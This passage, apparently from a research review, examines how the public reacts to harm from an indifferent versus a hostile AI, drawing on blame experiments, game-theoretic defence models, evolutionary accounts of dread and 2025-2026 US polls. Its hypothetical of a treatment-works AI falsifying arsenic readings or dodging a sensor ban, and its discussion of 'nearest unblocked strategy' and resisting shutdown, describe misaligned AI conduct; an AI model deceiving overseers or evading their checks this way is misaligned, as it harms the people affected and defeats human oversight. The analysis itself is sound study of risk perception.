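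Outrage at an algorithm depended a good deal on the people behind it. In a study of 964 people, outrage averaged 5.85 out of 7 for a human screener and 5.52 for an algorithm. When participants read that the algorithm came from a firm run by men and known for treating women badly, outrage rose to 5.83. It fell to 4.96 when the firm was run by women and paid everyone equally. This fits the company results in the table, where people who knew about the discrimination were no less outraged at a company that used an algorithm. In another study, though, people who compared two discriminating companies side by side were a little less negative about the one that used an algorithm.

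A survey of Norwegian technology workers found that the difference between outrage at a person and outrage at a machine was larger among those who said they knew more about AI. Those who said they knew the least were about equally outraged at both. Experts may therefore be poor judges of how an ordinary audience will react to a harmful AI.

### Evidence on the other side

A conference poster, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), reported the opposite about motive. Across four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who had discriminated in the same way. Yochanan Bigman worked on both projects. The poster's abstract gives no effect sizes and doesn't describe the stories, so the reason for the different results is hard to tell. The eight studies deserve more weight for now because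 they come with full methods and data. Perceived motive shaped how people reacted in both projects, and the results differ only on which agent people thought had the worse motive.

In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, participants saw more bias in an algorithm trained on their own decisions than in those decisions, even when the algorithm's decisions were identical to theirs. They saw about as much bias in the algorithm as in other people. People don't always seem to regard algorithms as neutral, and may simply be reluctant to see bias in themselves.

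Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) pose the more serious challenge in *How Humans Judge Machines*. They gave 5,904 Americans dozens of scenarios in which either a person or a machine did the same thing, and concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Participants attributed either a lot of intention or very little to humans, and a moderate amount to machines. So they excused humans more readily than machines for accidents, but less readily for acts that looked deliberate.

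The type of harm also mattered: people judged humans more harshly than machines for unfair treatment, as in Bigman's hiring stories, but judged machines more harshly for physical harm. Differences in perceived intention explained most of the harsher judgment of humans, but not the harsher judgment of machines. An AI catastrophe, like arsenic in the water, would involve physical harm, so it would be risky to assume that people will react mildly to a dangerous AI just because they react mildly to a sexist algorithm.

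Hidalgo and colleagues also found that handing work to an AI tends to move responsibility up the chain of command, another sign that people look for a human to blame. Their participants read short descriptions of machines rather than dealing with real ones, but most people will also learn about a rogue AI by reading about it.

### Would an AI with feelings seem more dangerous?

Outrage at a past harm is different from fear of a future one. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring fear when they surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They defined subjective experience as perceiving the world from one's own point of view and having feelings such as pleasure and pain.

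Among the public, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed. Among the researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Neither group had a consensus on whether such systems would behave more morally towards people.

This could be a problem for anyone explaining an indifferent AI, because people who think feelings make an AI more dangerous may be reassured to hear that it feels nothing. They may assume that a system without feelings can't want anything, and so has no reason to resist being switched off or to deceive anyone. The survey didn't collect people's reasons, though, and people often agree with statements they have no strong view about. It also covered experience but not agency or malice. In the experiments with the fictional AI Corion, making the AI autonomous only slightly raised the harm people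 expected from AI.

The public's median estimate of the chance that AI systems have subjective experience was 5% for existing systems, 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100. Strong majorities of both groups surveyed said that a system with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions. So if people come to see AI systems as having minds, they may become more willing to blame them.

### Faulty machine or callous person

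Together, these studies support the hypothesis that the public would react to a misaligned AI as they do to a faulty machine if they see it as a tool, but as they do to a callous person if they see it as an agent that knows what it is doing.

Suppose townspeople learn that the AI at the treatment works falsified the arsenic readings. Some people will see a tool. They will want it repaired or replaced, and will be angry mainly with the company that installed it. Others will see an agent that knew people would fall ill and carried on anyway, and they will judge it much as Knobe's readers judged the chairman. They will also want to know what else it might do, because an agent that ignores people's interests in one place will probably ignore them elsewhere. The AI did the same thing in both cases, so the reaction depends on how much people think it knew.

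The point about the faulty machine needs some qualification. Hidalgo and colleagues found that people can be harsh on a machine that causes physical harm. Anger at the company may also lead people to demand as much action as anger at the AI would.

The half about the callous person has less direct support, and one experiment counts against it. Bigman and colleagues described the hiring algorithm to 801 people either as a mathematical tool or as something "just like a human" that forms its own tastes and opinions. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100, but outrage stayed at 52. The researchers suggest that seeing a machine as humanlike also makes people more trusting and forgiving, which could have offset the effect of the perceived prejudice.

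That experiment wasn't a very strong test, because the description only partly made the algorithm seem humanlike. People who read the humanlike version still rated the algorithm at 40 for being like a human and 67 for being like a machine. They also read that the algorithm had preferences, but not that it knew it was harming anyone, whereas Knobe's chairman knew about the harm because his vice-president had told him.

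People may readily see an agent at work once something has gone wrong. Walmsley and O'Madagain cite research showing that people are more likely to think an agent caused an event if the event is bad. Even six-month-old babies are more likely to treat a mechanical claw as an agent when it does something bad than when it does something good. People might therefore see an AI as a tool until they learn it has caused harm, and only then as a culprit, which would be too late for anyone trying to warn them beforehand.

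A direct test would use several versions of the same poisoned-water story. In one, the AI doesn't know about the illness; in another, it knows but gives the illness no weight; and in a third, it wants people to fall ill. Three more versions would replace the AI with a human plant manager. Participants would separately rate their anger at the AI or manager, their anger at the company and their fear of further harm. If the hypothesis is right, reactions to the AI that gives the illness no weight should be much closer to reactions to the AI that wants it than to reactions to the AI that doesn't know.

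## How much malice should count in judging a danger

Ames and Fiske's participants were mistaken when they overestimated the cost of a deliberate water shortage, because the sum had a correct answer. It is harder to say whether people are wrong to fear an enemy more than a storm that has killed just as many people. Unlike a storm, an enemy might study our defences and try again after failing, although we can sometimes deter or punish him. An enemy's ability to adapt and persist could justify part of the extra fear, but only if indifferent threats lack that ability.

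### Ten sites and a limited budget

Suppose ten sites each lose 10 people a year to some hazard, and there is enough money to guard five. Guarding a site prevents 80% of the deaths there. If the hazard is flash floods, the guarded sites lose 2 people each and the others still lose 10, so the total falls from 100 deaths a year to 60.

Now suppose the deaths come from an attacker who strikes ten times a year and kills 10 people each time. Once he sees the guards, he moves every attack to the unguarded sites and still kills 100 people a year. He killed as many people as the floods before anyone spent any money, but afterwards he kills 40 more a year than they do. If the same budget could prevent 40% of the deaths at all ten sites, the total would be 60 in both cases, because he would gain nothing by moving his attacks.

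This attacker loses nothing by moving, which is an extreme assumption. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, used game theory to model an attacker who also decides how much effort to make. They found that stronger defences can lead him to make less effort, because the expected gain is smaller, or more, to make up for the lower chance of success. In one example, the defender should guard a site against attack if it is the only target, but against natural disasters if there is a second target that the attacker values much more.

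Zhuang and Bier conclude that protecting individual sites against terrorism tends to become less worthwhile as the number of targets grows, and that the US Department of Homeland Security may have overemphasized terrorism. So terrorism can be more dangerous than flooding and still be a weaker reason to protect individual sites. Their conclusion doesn't cover measures such as intelligence and border security, which protect many sites at once. They also assume that each side knows what the other wants and can do.

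### What an attacker can find out

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) criticizes analysts for treating terrorism like an earthquake, multiplying the chance of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can respond to a forecast. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker reads the ranking and picks the one in the middle, the attacks the experts thought most likely never happen.

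Their main example has two attack plans, each of which would kill a million people if it worked. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. The defender can save 900,000 of the million by preparing heavily for one plan, or 800,000 by preparing more lightly for both. An attacker who must choose without knowing which plan would work will pick B. Preparing heavily for B then saves 540,000 lives on average, against 480,000 for preparing for both. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, he will switch to A the 40% of the time that it wouldn't. Preparing for both then saves 576,000 lives on average, while preparing heavily for B still saves 540,000.

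His research also raises his chance of success from 60% to 72% (60% plus 30% of the remaining 40%). Brown and Cox suggest that giving the attacker even better information might help the defender, because if he could research both plans, he would call off the attack when neither would work. By their own numbers, though, he would still find a working plan 72% of the time, so he would kill just as many people as if he had researched only B.

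### Adaptation without hatred

None of these calculations depends on the attacker's hatred. We could replace him with a waste company whose illegal dumping kills 10 people a year at each of the ten sites. When inspectors guard five sites, the company sends its lorries to the other five. It only wants cheap disposal, but the inspectors may achieve as little as the guards did against the attacker.

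Real companies do something similar. In *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, Gibson (2019) studied American factories under the Clean Air Act, which regulates air pollution more strictly in some counties than in others. Regulated plants more than doubled their emissions into water. Regulating an average plant also raised air emissions at the same firm's unregulated plants, by 11% in Gibson's final estimate. Gibson's 2016 working paper estimated a 13% rise, enough to cancel 57% of the reduction at regulated firms. If the waste company moved its dumping to the same extent, guarding five sites would cut deaths from 100 to about 83, a smaller reduction than with the floods but a larger one than with the attacker.

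AI safety researchers have described the same problem in machines. According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, if we forbid an AI system's preferred plan, it will often choose the most similar plan we did not forbid. If its goal is to make people happy and its makers forbid it to give them heroin, it may find another drug with much the same effect. If engineers at the treatment works forbid the AI to alter the arsenic readings, it might run clean water past the sensor whenever a reading is due. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the substitute may be just as dangerous as the plan it replaces.

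The argument applies only if the AI chooses actions for their results and has so many possible actions that nobody can list all the bad ones. In noughts and crosses, we could list them. The argument is about how a search for solutions works in principle, and only experiments can show how often real AI systems behave this way.

Persistence doesn't require hatred either. Brown and Cox point out that a patient attacker can wait for a day when his chances are good. Suppose those chances vary evenly between 0 and 100%. If he strikes on a random day, he succeeds half the time, but if he waits for a chance of at least 80%, he succeeds 90% of the time. An AI that plans ahead could wait in the same way. Some kinds of adaptation don't even require a mind, since bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics.

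### Where hostility does make a difference

An indifferent agent stops doing harm once the harm no longer serves its goal. Suppose a company's illegal dumping is killing people. If the city opens a safe waste site that costs less to use, the company will switch to it and the deaths will end. No such offer would stop an attacker whose goal is the deaths themselves.

| Measure | Deaths from floods | Deaths from the waste company | Deaths from the attacker |
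|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Guard five sites, with 80% effect | 60 | about 83 to 100 | 100 |
| Guard all ten sites, with 40% effect | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Offer a cheaper and harmless way to reach the goal | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The last row gives the strongest reason to fear malice more than indifference. How far it applies to AI is uncertain, because we would have to know what the AI was pursuing before we could offer it a harmless alternative. An AI whose goal has no natural end, such as making as much of something as possible, might also never run out of reasons to do harm. Some enemies, though, can be paid to stop. Zhuang and Bier raise the idea of paying an attacker to give up, perhaps on condition that he surrenders his weapons, so that other people can't pose as attackers to get the money. That might work on the extortionist who poisons the water for a ransom.

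A hostile agent also aims at people, while the waste company has no reason to prefer a crowded site to an empty one, so comparing the two again confounds malice with aiming.

Deterrence is a weaker reason to fear enemies more, because someone we can deter is less dangerous than he would otherwise be. It does justify a different kind of reaction, since anger and punishment may change what an agent does next but can't change what a river does. But this applies to indifferent agents too. A large fine may work better on the waste company than on a fanatic, because the company cares about money. It would probably work on an AI company for the same reason. Penalising the AI itself is less promising, because it may only learn to find the nearest plan that avoids the penalty.

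Malice may also matter as a warning of what someone would do with more power. EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* argues that people with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits seem more likely than average to gain power, and much more likely to do great harm once they have it. That harm could take many forms, from starting wars to building a totalitarian state, so it makes sense to worry about such people before they have a particular plan. The entry doesn't estimate how much this adds to the danger. It also compares malevolent people with ordinary ones, most of whom care about others to some extent, rather than with powerful agents who don't care at all.

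### What natural selection might have favoured

Some evolutionary theorists argue that a fear can be useful even if it is out of proportion to the danger. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) starts from the two mistakes we can make about a threat, which are reacting to one that isn't there and ignoring one that is. If ignoring a real threat does much more harm, it is better to react too often. Suppose running from a harmless stranger does us 1 unit of harm and ignoring an attacker does 99. We should then run whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%, although at that level we would be running from harmless people 99 times out of 100. Engineers make smoke alarms oversensitive for the same reason.

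This explains cautious behaviour but not false beliefs, since someone could run from a 1% chance of danger while knowing it is 1%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that selection favoured distorted beliefs because brains can't keep track of all the relevant harms and probabilities, and a built-in bias is quicker and perhaps uses fewer biological resources. They call the whole account error management theory. One of the works they cite applies it to governments, on the grounds that overestimating rivals' aggression is a better mistake than trusting them and being attacked. That work uses verbal reasoning rather than a mathematical model. If two rival states both have the bias, each may arm in response to the other.

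The theory requires only uncertainty and one kind of error that does more harm than the other, so malice has no special role in it. A smoke alarm reacts to arson and to faulty wiring in the same way. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2003 paper which concluded that society's alarms for environmental damage are not sensitive enough, because inaction does so much more harm than action. This is a reason to worry more about an indifferent threat. Johnson and colleagues also warn that biases which suited our ancestors may do damage now that the probabilities and the harm from each error are different. We can't learn from evolution how much harm a false alarm about AI would do, and it could do a lot if it stopped people from developing something useful.

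In *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) defend a different fear, that of events that kill many people at once. They compared such an event with a risk that kills the same number over ten years, simulating first groups of 160 people, similar in size to early human groups, and then the population of the United States. They measured the losses in people-years, each equal to one person alive for one year. The sudden event usually caused a greater loss, especially when it killed children and young adults, who might otherwise have had children of their own. The researchers therefore call the stronger fear of sudden events "ecologically rational".

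Much of this result seems to come from timing. In the simulations, the sudden event always strikes just as the slower risk begins, so its victims die earlier on average. Ignoring births, if 100 people die in year 1, the population loses 450 more people-years than if 10 people die in each of years 1 to 10. If the sudden event strikes in year 10 instead, the population loses 450 fewer, and if it is equally likely to strike in any year of the decade, there is no difference on average. The result also concerns how many people die at once rather than why they die, since the paper's examples of sudden events include earthquakes and pandemics as well as terrorism.

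Fear may also level off too soon as the death toll rises. The nine experiments in *The Risks We Dread* suggest that it stops growing at roughly 100 to 150 deaths, about the size of a typical social circle. The pattern appeared for diseases, earthquakes and factory accidents, none of which involve malice. It may come from a time when losing one's group was often fatal, or people may find larger numbers hard to imagine. Either way, we shouldn't expect people to fear a disaster that kills a million much more than one that kills a hundred.

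The most careful of these models, in *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'* (McNamara, Dall and Houston, 2025), tracks the carriers of a single gene that affects how people respond to risk. Suppose one group of 100 carriers loses 30% of its members in each of two generations, while another loses 60% in one generation and none in the other. The average loss per generation is 30% in both groups, but the first ends with 49 members and the second with 40. Losses compound over generations, so a gene does worse when its carriers die together.

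If a catastrophe kills a share *p* of the carriers, the model multiplies the death rate from catastrophes by −ln(1 − *p*)/*p*. The multiplier is about 1.05 when *p* is 10%, 1.5 at 60% and 2.6 at 90%, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches 100%. Natural selection could therefore favour people who accept a higher personal risk of dying to avoid a disaster that would kill their relatives too.

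McNamara and colleagues criticise the Max Planck model for leaving out genes and for using a measure that depends on how many years one counts. But their own model works only if a disaster kills a large share of a gene's carriers, which is more likely if early humans seldom moved between groups or if all the groups faced the same weather. They accept that avoiding planes today makes no evolutionary sense unless many of one's close relatives are on board. McNamara went further in the University of Exeter's *Scientists find evolutionary explanation for “irrational” Dread Risk behaviour*, describing dread as a defence mechanism that protects "our genetic dynasty", but the model shows only that such a bias could have evolved.

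The catastrophes in the model could be storms, so it gives no reason to fear malice in particular. If anything, it suggests giving extra weight to any danger that could kill nearly everyone, including an indifferent AI. But the model describes what helps a gene spread, not what we ought to care about. It also doesn't show whether people will recognise a danger that none of their ancestors faced.

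### Do equal deaths deserve equal concern?

Even if we knew exactly how many people each danger would kill, we could still disagree about how much malice should count. One view is that dangers with equal expected deaths deserve equal concern. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff calls the case for this view the "irrationality argument" in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* (Wolff, 2006). British safety regulators valued preventing a death at about £1 million, yet the railways were considering spending close to £100 million per passenger saved on a system to stop trains passing red lights. Railway accidents killed about 6 passengers a year, and road accidents killed about 3,500 people. Spending the money on the roads would probably have saved far more lives, and the people saved would have had just as much to lose.

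Wolff replies that saving lives may not be the only purpose of safety policy. People can die in a house fire because a rat gnawed through a wire, an electrician was careless or an arsonist set the fire. A society might choose to spend more on catching arsonists even if inspecting the wiring would save more lives. We already seem to do this with murder and terrorism, since some of the spending on them would probably fail a test of £1 million per life saved.

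Wolff suggests two reasons for giving malice priority. One is moral outrage, and the other is that malicious people make life unpredictable, because nobody knows where an arsonist will strike next. But he notes that sharks in shallow water also make life unpredictable, and we don't blame them. A misaligned AI could have the same effect. Wolff defines recklessness as knowing that an action could cause harm and not taking this properly into account, which fits the mine's managers. But he discusses only malice in detail and doesn't say how much priority recklessness should get.

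Another reply is that deliberate killing damages trust and public order. After a murder, people may become afraid of their neighbours, stay at home at night or lose confidence in the police. The regulators Wolff discusses recognise a similar harm, in which a disaster damages the institutions that were supposed to prevent it. Someone who believes in equal concern for equal deaths can accept that these harms are real, because they come on top of the deaths and don't make the deaths themselves worse.

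Accidents and indifference can damage trust too. Wolff expects people to blame the railway much more for a train crash caused by poor track maintenance than for one caused by a car skidding onto the line, although nobody intended either. A company that knowingly released a dangerous AI might damage public trust more than a lone poisoner would, because people would ask why the government had allowed the release.

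Counting fear itself as a harm also risks circular reasoning. It may justify spending money to reduce fear, even on safety measures that are nearly useless. Wolff takes this possibility seriously because he doubts that public information can bring people's fears into line with the real risks. But then any exaggerated fear would justify spending to reduce it, and a large danger that frightened nobody would get no money for this reason.

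Wolff takes no final view on whether malice should count for more. The arguments so far support counting it, but mostly for its effects. We should first estimate how many people each agent would kill after adapting to our defences, then add any damage to trust as a separate harm. Someone who thinks a malicious death is worse in itself can add more, but should not justify the addition by the enemy's cunning, because the attacker's 100 deaths already include those from attacks he moved to unguarded sites.

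## What polls show about fear of AI misuse and of AI acting on its own

Americans tend to worry more about people using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm on its own. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 52% of adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming it. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. But 73% of adults in the same poll were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Perhaps people do fear autonomous AI, but less than they fear misuse, or perhaps many of the 73% were thinking of what people might do with AI.

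### A choice between people and machines

The 19-point difference is not a clear measure of how much more people fear hostile threats than indifferent ones, because Quinnipiac asked about human users and autonomous systems without mentioning motive. People who use AI to harm humanity presumably want the harm or need it, so they count as hostile. The autonomous systems could be anything from film robots that hate people to something like the AI at the treatment works. If most respondents pictured the robots, they were comparing two hostile threats, and their answers are not evidence about indifferent ones.

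People may also have chosen the answer about humans for reasons that have little to do with malice. Scams and faked videos are more familiar than an AI agent that acts against its users, and some people doubt that software can do anything by itself. Others may have been thinking of AI companies, since 74% of adults in the poll had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Someone worried about a company releasing an unsafe system to make money might well pick the answer about humans, even though that company would be indifferent, like the mine's managers.

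A forced choice also doesn't show how strongly people feel. Suppose three people rate their fear of misuse and of autonomous AI out of 10. The first rates them 9 and 8, the second 8 and 7, and the third 3 and 6. Two of the three would pick misuse as the greater fear, but autonomous AI has the higher average rating (7.0 against 6.7).

In Quinnipiac's poll, at least 25% of adults both chose the humans and were concerned about human survival. That is the overlap if all of the 48% who didn't choose the humans were concerned, and it is nearly half of the 52% who did choose them. The true share is probably higher. We can't conclude that these people fear autonomous AI, though, because the survival question didn't specify whether the threat would come from the systems themselves or from their users.

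### One danger at a time

Other polls asked about AI dangers without making people choose between them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, although even more have a different worry about them. But "to harm people" suggests that harm is the AI's aim, so many of those who agreed may have had a hostile machine in mind.

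*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults conducted in September. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's. Seventeen percent of adults were "almost certain" that AI could do it, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. The article's title overstates these results, since people can see a moderate chance of disaster without being terrified, and can be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity without expecting that it will.

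Wording like this probably explains much of the difference between headlines. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could "potentially" threaten survival, which is very easy to agree with. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June, in which only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The polls covered different groups in different months, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they are what we would expect if a minority of people think a catastrophe is likely and many more think it possible.

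Rating issues separately has its own weakness, because people can call every issue important. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, questioned 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. They came from a panel that recruits people by random selection instead of letting them volunteer, and the margin of error was 2.9 points either way. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. But about as many said the same about protecting workers. Someone might also favour human control for reasons unrelated to rogue AI, such as not wanting software to decide who gets a job.

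### What people bring up themselves

All these questions named a danger before asking about it. The polling company Civiqs instead asked Americans, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?", and let them type an answer. For Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the company sorted 4,565 answers by the concern each person expressed most strongly:

| Main concern | Share |
|---|---|
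| Mistakes and false information | 21% |
| Malicious use by bad actors | 14% |
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% |
| Jobs and the economy | 9% |
| Deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud | 8% |
| AI becoming autonomous | 8% |
| Privacy and data security | 7% |
| Biased programming and output | 7% |
| Environment | 2% |
| Education and cheating | 1% |

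If we count deepfakes and fraud as misuse, misuse comes to 22%, nearly three times the share for autonomous AI. In Quinnipiac's forced-choice question, the ratio was only about 1.6 to 1. People seem more likely to pick autonomous AI from a list than to think of it themselves.

But the most common answer was mistakes, which nobody intends, so something besides malice must also bring dangers to mind. Many people probably named problems they had seen themselves. One wrote that AI had given them wrong information several times.

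The 8% who named autonomous AI feared different things. Many mentioned *Terminator* or other stories in which computers attack people. But one respondent thought AI might come to "work outside the parameters of its makers", which requires no hostility. Some people who complained about a lack of control also worried about indifference, but on the part of companies, which they thought were putting profit before safety.

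These percentages are rough. Civiqs worded the question as if AI were unsafe and left out the few people who said it wasn't. It also counted only one concern per person, which undercounts any danger that people tended to mention second. Civiqs used AI to help sort the answers, and its staff then reviewed them.

### Why some people rejected the warning in 2023

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research group Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Its follow-up study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked a new sample to explain their answers. In that sample 31.2% disagreed, and the study reports their reasons as shares of that group. The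 last column of the table converts these to rough shares of the whole sample.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Share of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI can't do harm because it isn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough | 5% | 2% |

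The last reason is the most relevant to an indifferent AI. One person in that group thought AI was unlikely "to have a reason to take over because they don't experience actual emotion". This person assumed that a machine that doesn't hate us is safe, which is the mistake that someone explaining misalignment has to worry about. But only about 2% of the whole sample gave any reason of this kind, and some of them were talking about intelligence rather than feelings. Most of the public in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues agreed that feelings would make an AI more dangerous. So few people seem to come up with the idea themselves, though many accept it when asked about it.

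The belief that AI will stay under human control was a little more common. Some people said that AI only does what people program it to do, and one asked why nobody could just switch the computer off. Their reason was that AI couldn't act against its makers' wishes, not that it lacked malice, so explaining an AI's motives wouldn't answer their objection.

Most of the other objections were about ranking or timing. Many people objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so some may have thought AI dangerous and still said no. People also often named climate change as a more important problem. Climate change has no villain either, so these people can't have been ranking dangers by malice alone.

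### Worried, but about something else first

People can believe in a danger without giving it much attention. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and also put AI there.

About 7% (2 out of 27) of voters who thought AI would probably end humanity put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% (4 out of 73) of everyone else. Rounding could shift these figures by a point or two, but the belief seems to have made hardly any difference to how people ranked AI.

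The title of Jain's article says these voters "don't care", which goes too far. They could list only two concerns, so someone who can't pay the rent may leave out extinction even if it worries them. People may also think the danger is far away, or that no politician can do anything about it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story about the AP-NORC poll, quotes a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry about AI is losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

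A lack of malice can't fully explain the 6%, because voters who cared mainly about criminals or terrorists using AI could also have put AI in their top two, and hardly anyone did so for any reason.

### Who wrote the question

Demand Progress, a campaign group with an interest in the results, also published a poll, *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). Between 6 and 11 September 2025, the Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance" by developing weapons of mass destruction or blackmailing users. Of these, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

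This question is double-barrelled, because it asks about two things and allows only one answer. Someone who fears terrorists with a chatbot would say yes, and so would someone who fears an AI that blackmails people, so the 63% figure doesn't show which danger frightens people more. It's also a little surprising that 17% said no, since the question asks only whether AI "could" be used dangerously.

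The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Half thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if its makers developed it without proper safeguards. People who expect good safeguards could agree with this without being worried. The claim is also nearly true by definition, since we might say that any AI that did great harm lacked proper safeguards.

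None of this makes the figures false. In the same survey, just under half of adults could correctly assess AI's ability to deceive people, a finding a campaigner might not have wanted. Even fewer could correctly assess its ability to stop people from shutting it down. This suggests that some people overlook autonomous AI because they don't know what existing systems can do. Civiqs also has a commercial interest, since it recommends tracking public attitudes to AI in its report and says it specialises in this.

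Reading a poll's exact questions is usually more useful than dismissing it because of its sponsor. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefs people on an issue before asking for their views. Its questionnaire treats bad actors and uncontrollable AI as separate dangers, which avoids the problem of asking about two things in one question. But the briefing also mentions that people who develop AI are among those concerned, which could make respondents more worried. Their answers are better evidence of what an informed public would think than of what the public thinks now.

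### Has the public become more afraid?

The September polls may have been taken at a moment of unusual alarm. According to Landymore, an Anthropic researcher had just quit and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI companies to cooperate on slowing down.

To see whether opinion has changed, we need answers to the same question from different dates. Gallup (2026), Pew Research Center (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll have all repeated general questions about AI. Quinnipiac's September result follows its 30 March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) adds a measure of anger.

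| Answer | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 50% in June 2025 | 52% in June 2026 |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19% in late 2024 | 30% in August 2026 |

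Gallup's figures fell and then rose again, so they show a sharp increase since 2025 but no change since 2023. Among adults under 30, though, the share who saw more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Pew's increase of 2 points is too small to mean much, because the latest poll alone has a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 points.

Quinnipiac's figures are higher than Gallup's at least partly because only Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% did. Such differences make it risky to compare polls from different organisations. Answers to Gallup's repeated question show no sign that opinion has reversed, but comparing one of Rethink Priorities' early surveys with Quinnipiac's poll would suggest a complete reversal. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 48% leaned towards thinking that AI would do more good than harm and 31% towards more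 harm, while Quinnipiac found 34% for more good and 53% for more harm.

Concern about the speed of AI development also seems fairly steady. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, and AP-NORC found 64% in September, after the warnings about rogue AI agents. Pew also let respondents say they were not sure, and 16% did.

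The increase in anger is the largest relative change in the table, and it may matter most if anger makes people demand action. People in Bigman's experiments were angrier at a discriminating algorithm when it came from a firm with a bad record. Much of the anger in the table may therefore be at companies rather than their systems, which would fit Quinnipiac's finding about trust in the companies' leaders.

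These repeated questions show that Americans have become somewhat more negative about AI since 2025. None of them is about AI acting on its own, so they don't show whether Americans have become more afraid of that.

### Afraid of it, but more afraid of other things

These polls all cover Americans, but the German survey by Brauner and colleagues allows a rough comparison. The German public also rated loss of control as less risky than criminal misuse but much riskier than the average scenario.

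Few pollsters have asked about harm without intent. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable ones. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% must have agreed with both, so for some of them "harmful" may have meant only a few side effects. Respondents also weren't told whether the AI would be pursuing a goal of its own. Still, the result suggests that most people can expect harm from AI without imagining that anybody wants it.

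Most Americans seem to fear AI acting on its own, at least when asked about it. They rank it below misuse when they have to choose, and few mention it first or base their vote on it. The problem is more that people pay little attention to the risk than that they don't believe in it.

We should be less confident about how people would react to an indifferent AI, because none of these polls described one. Some people who fear autonomous AI are thinking of *Terminator*, and they might relax if they heard that a real one would not be hostile. The 2023 answers suggest that few people reason this way without prompting. An indifferent AI would probably still frighten people, but less than a hostile threat.

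## How fear and blame affect support for AI safety policy

If people fear an indifferent AI less than a hostile one, they may also ask their governments for less protection from it. They might oppose regulation, prefer weak rules to strict ones, or want strict rules but vote based on other issues. The difference in fear could affect only one of these. Near-universal support for a law therefore doesn't settle much, since politicians can safely ignore the law if nobody's vote depends on it.

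### A war and a treaty

In *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, Sunstein (2007) asked why the United States had responded aggressively to terrorism while doing very little about climate change. The Iraq War had already cost the country more than the expected cost of the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions.

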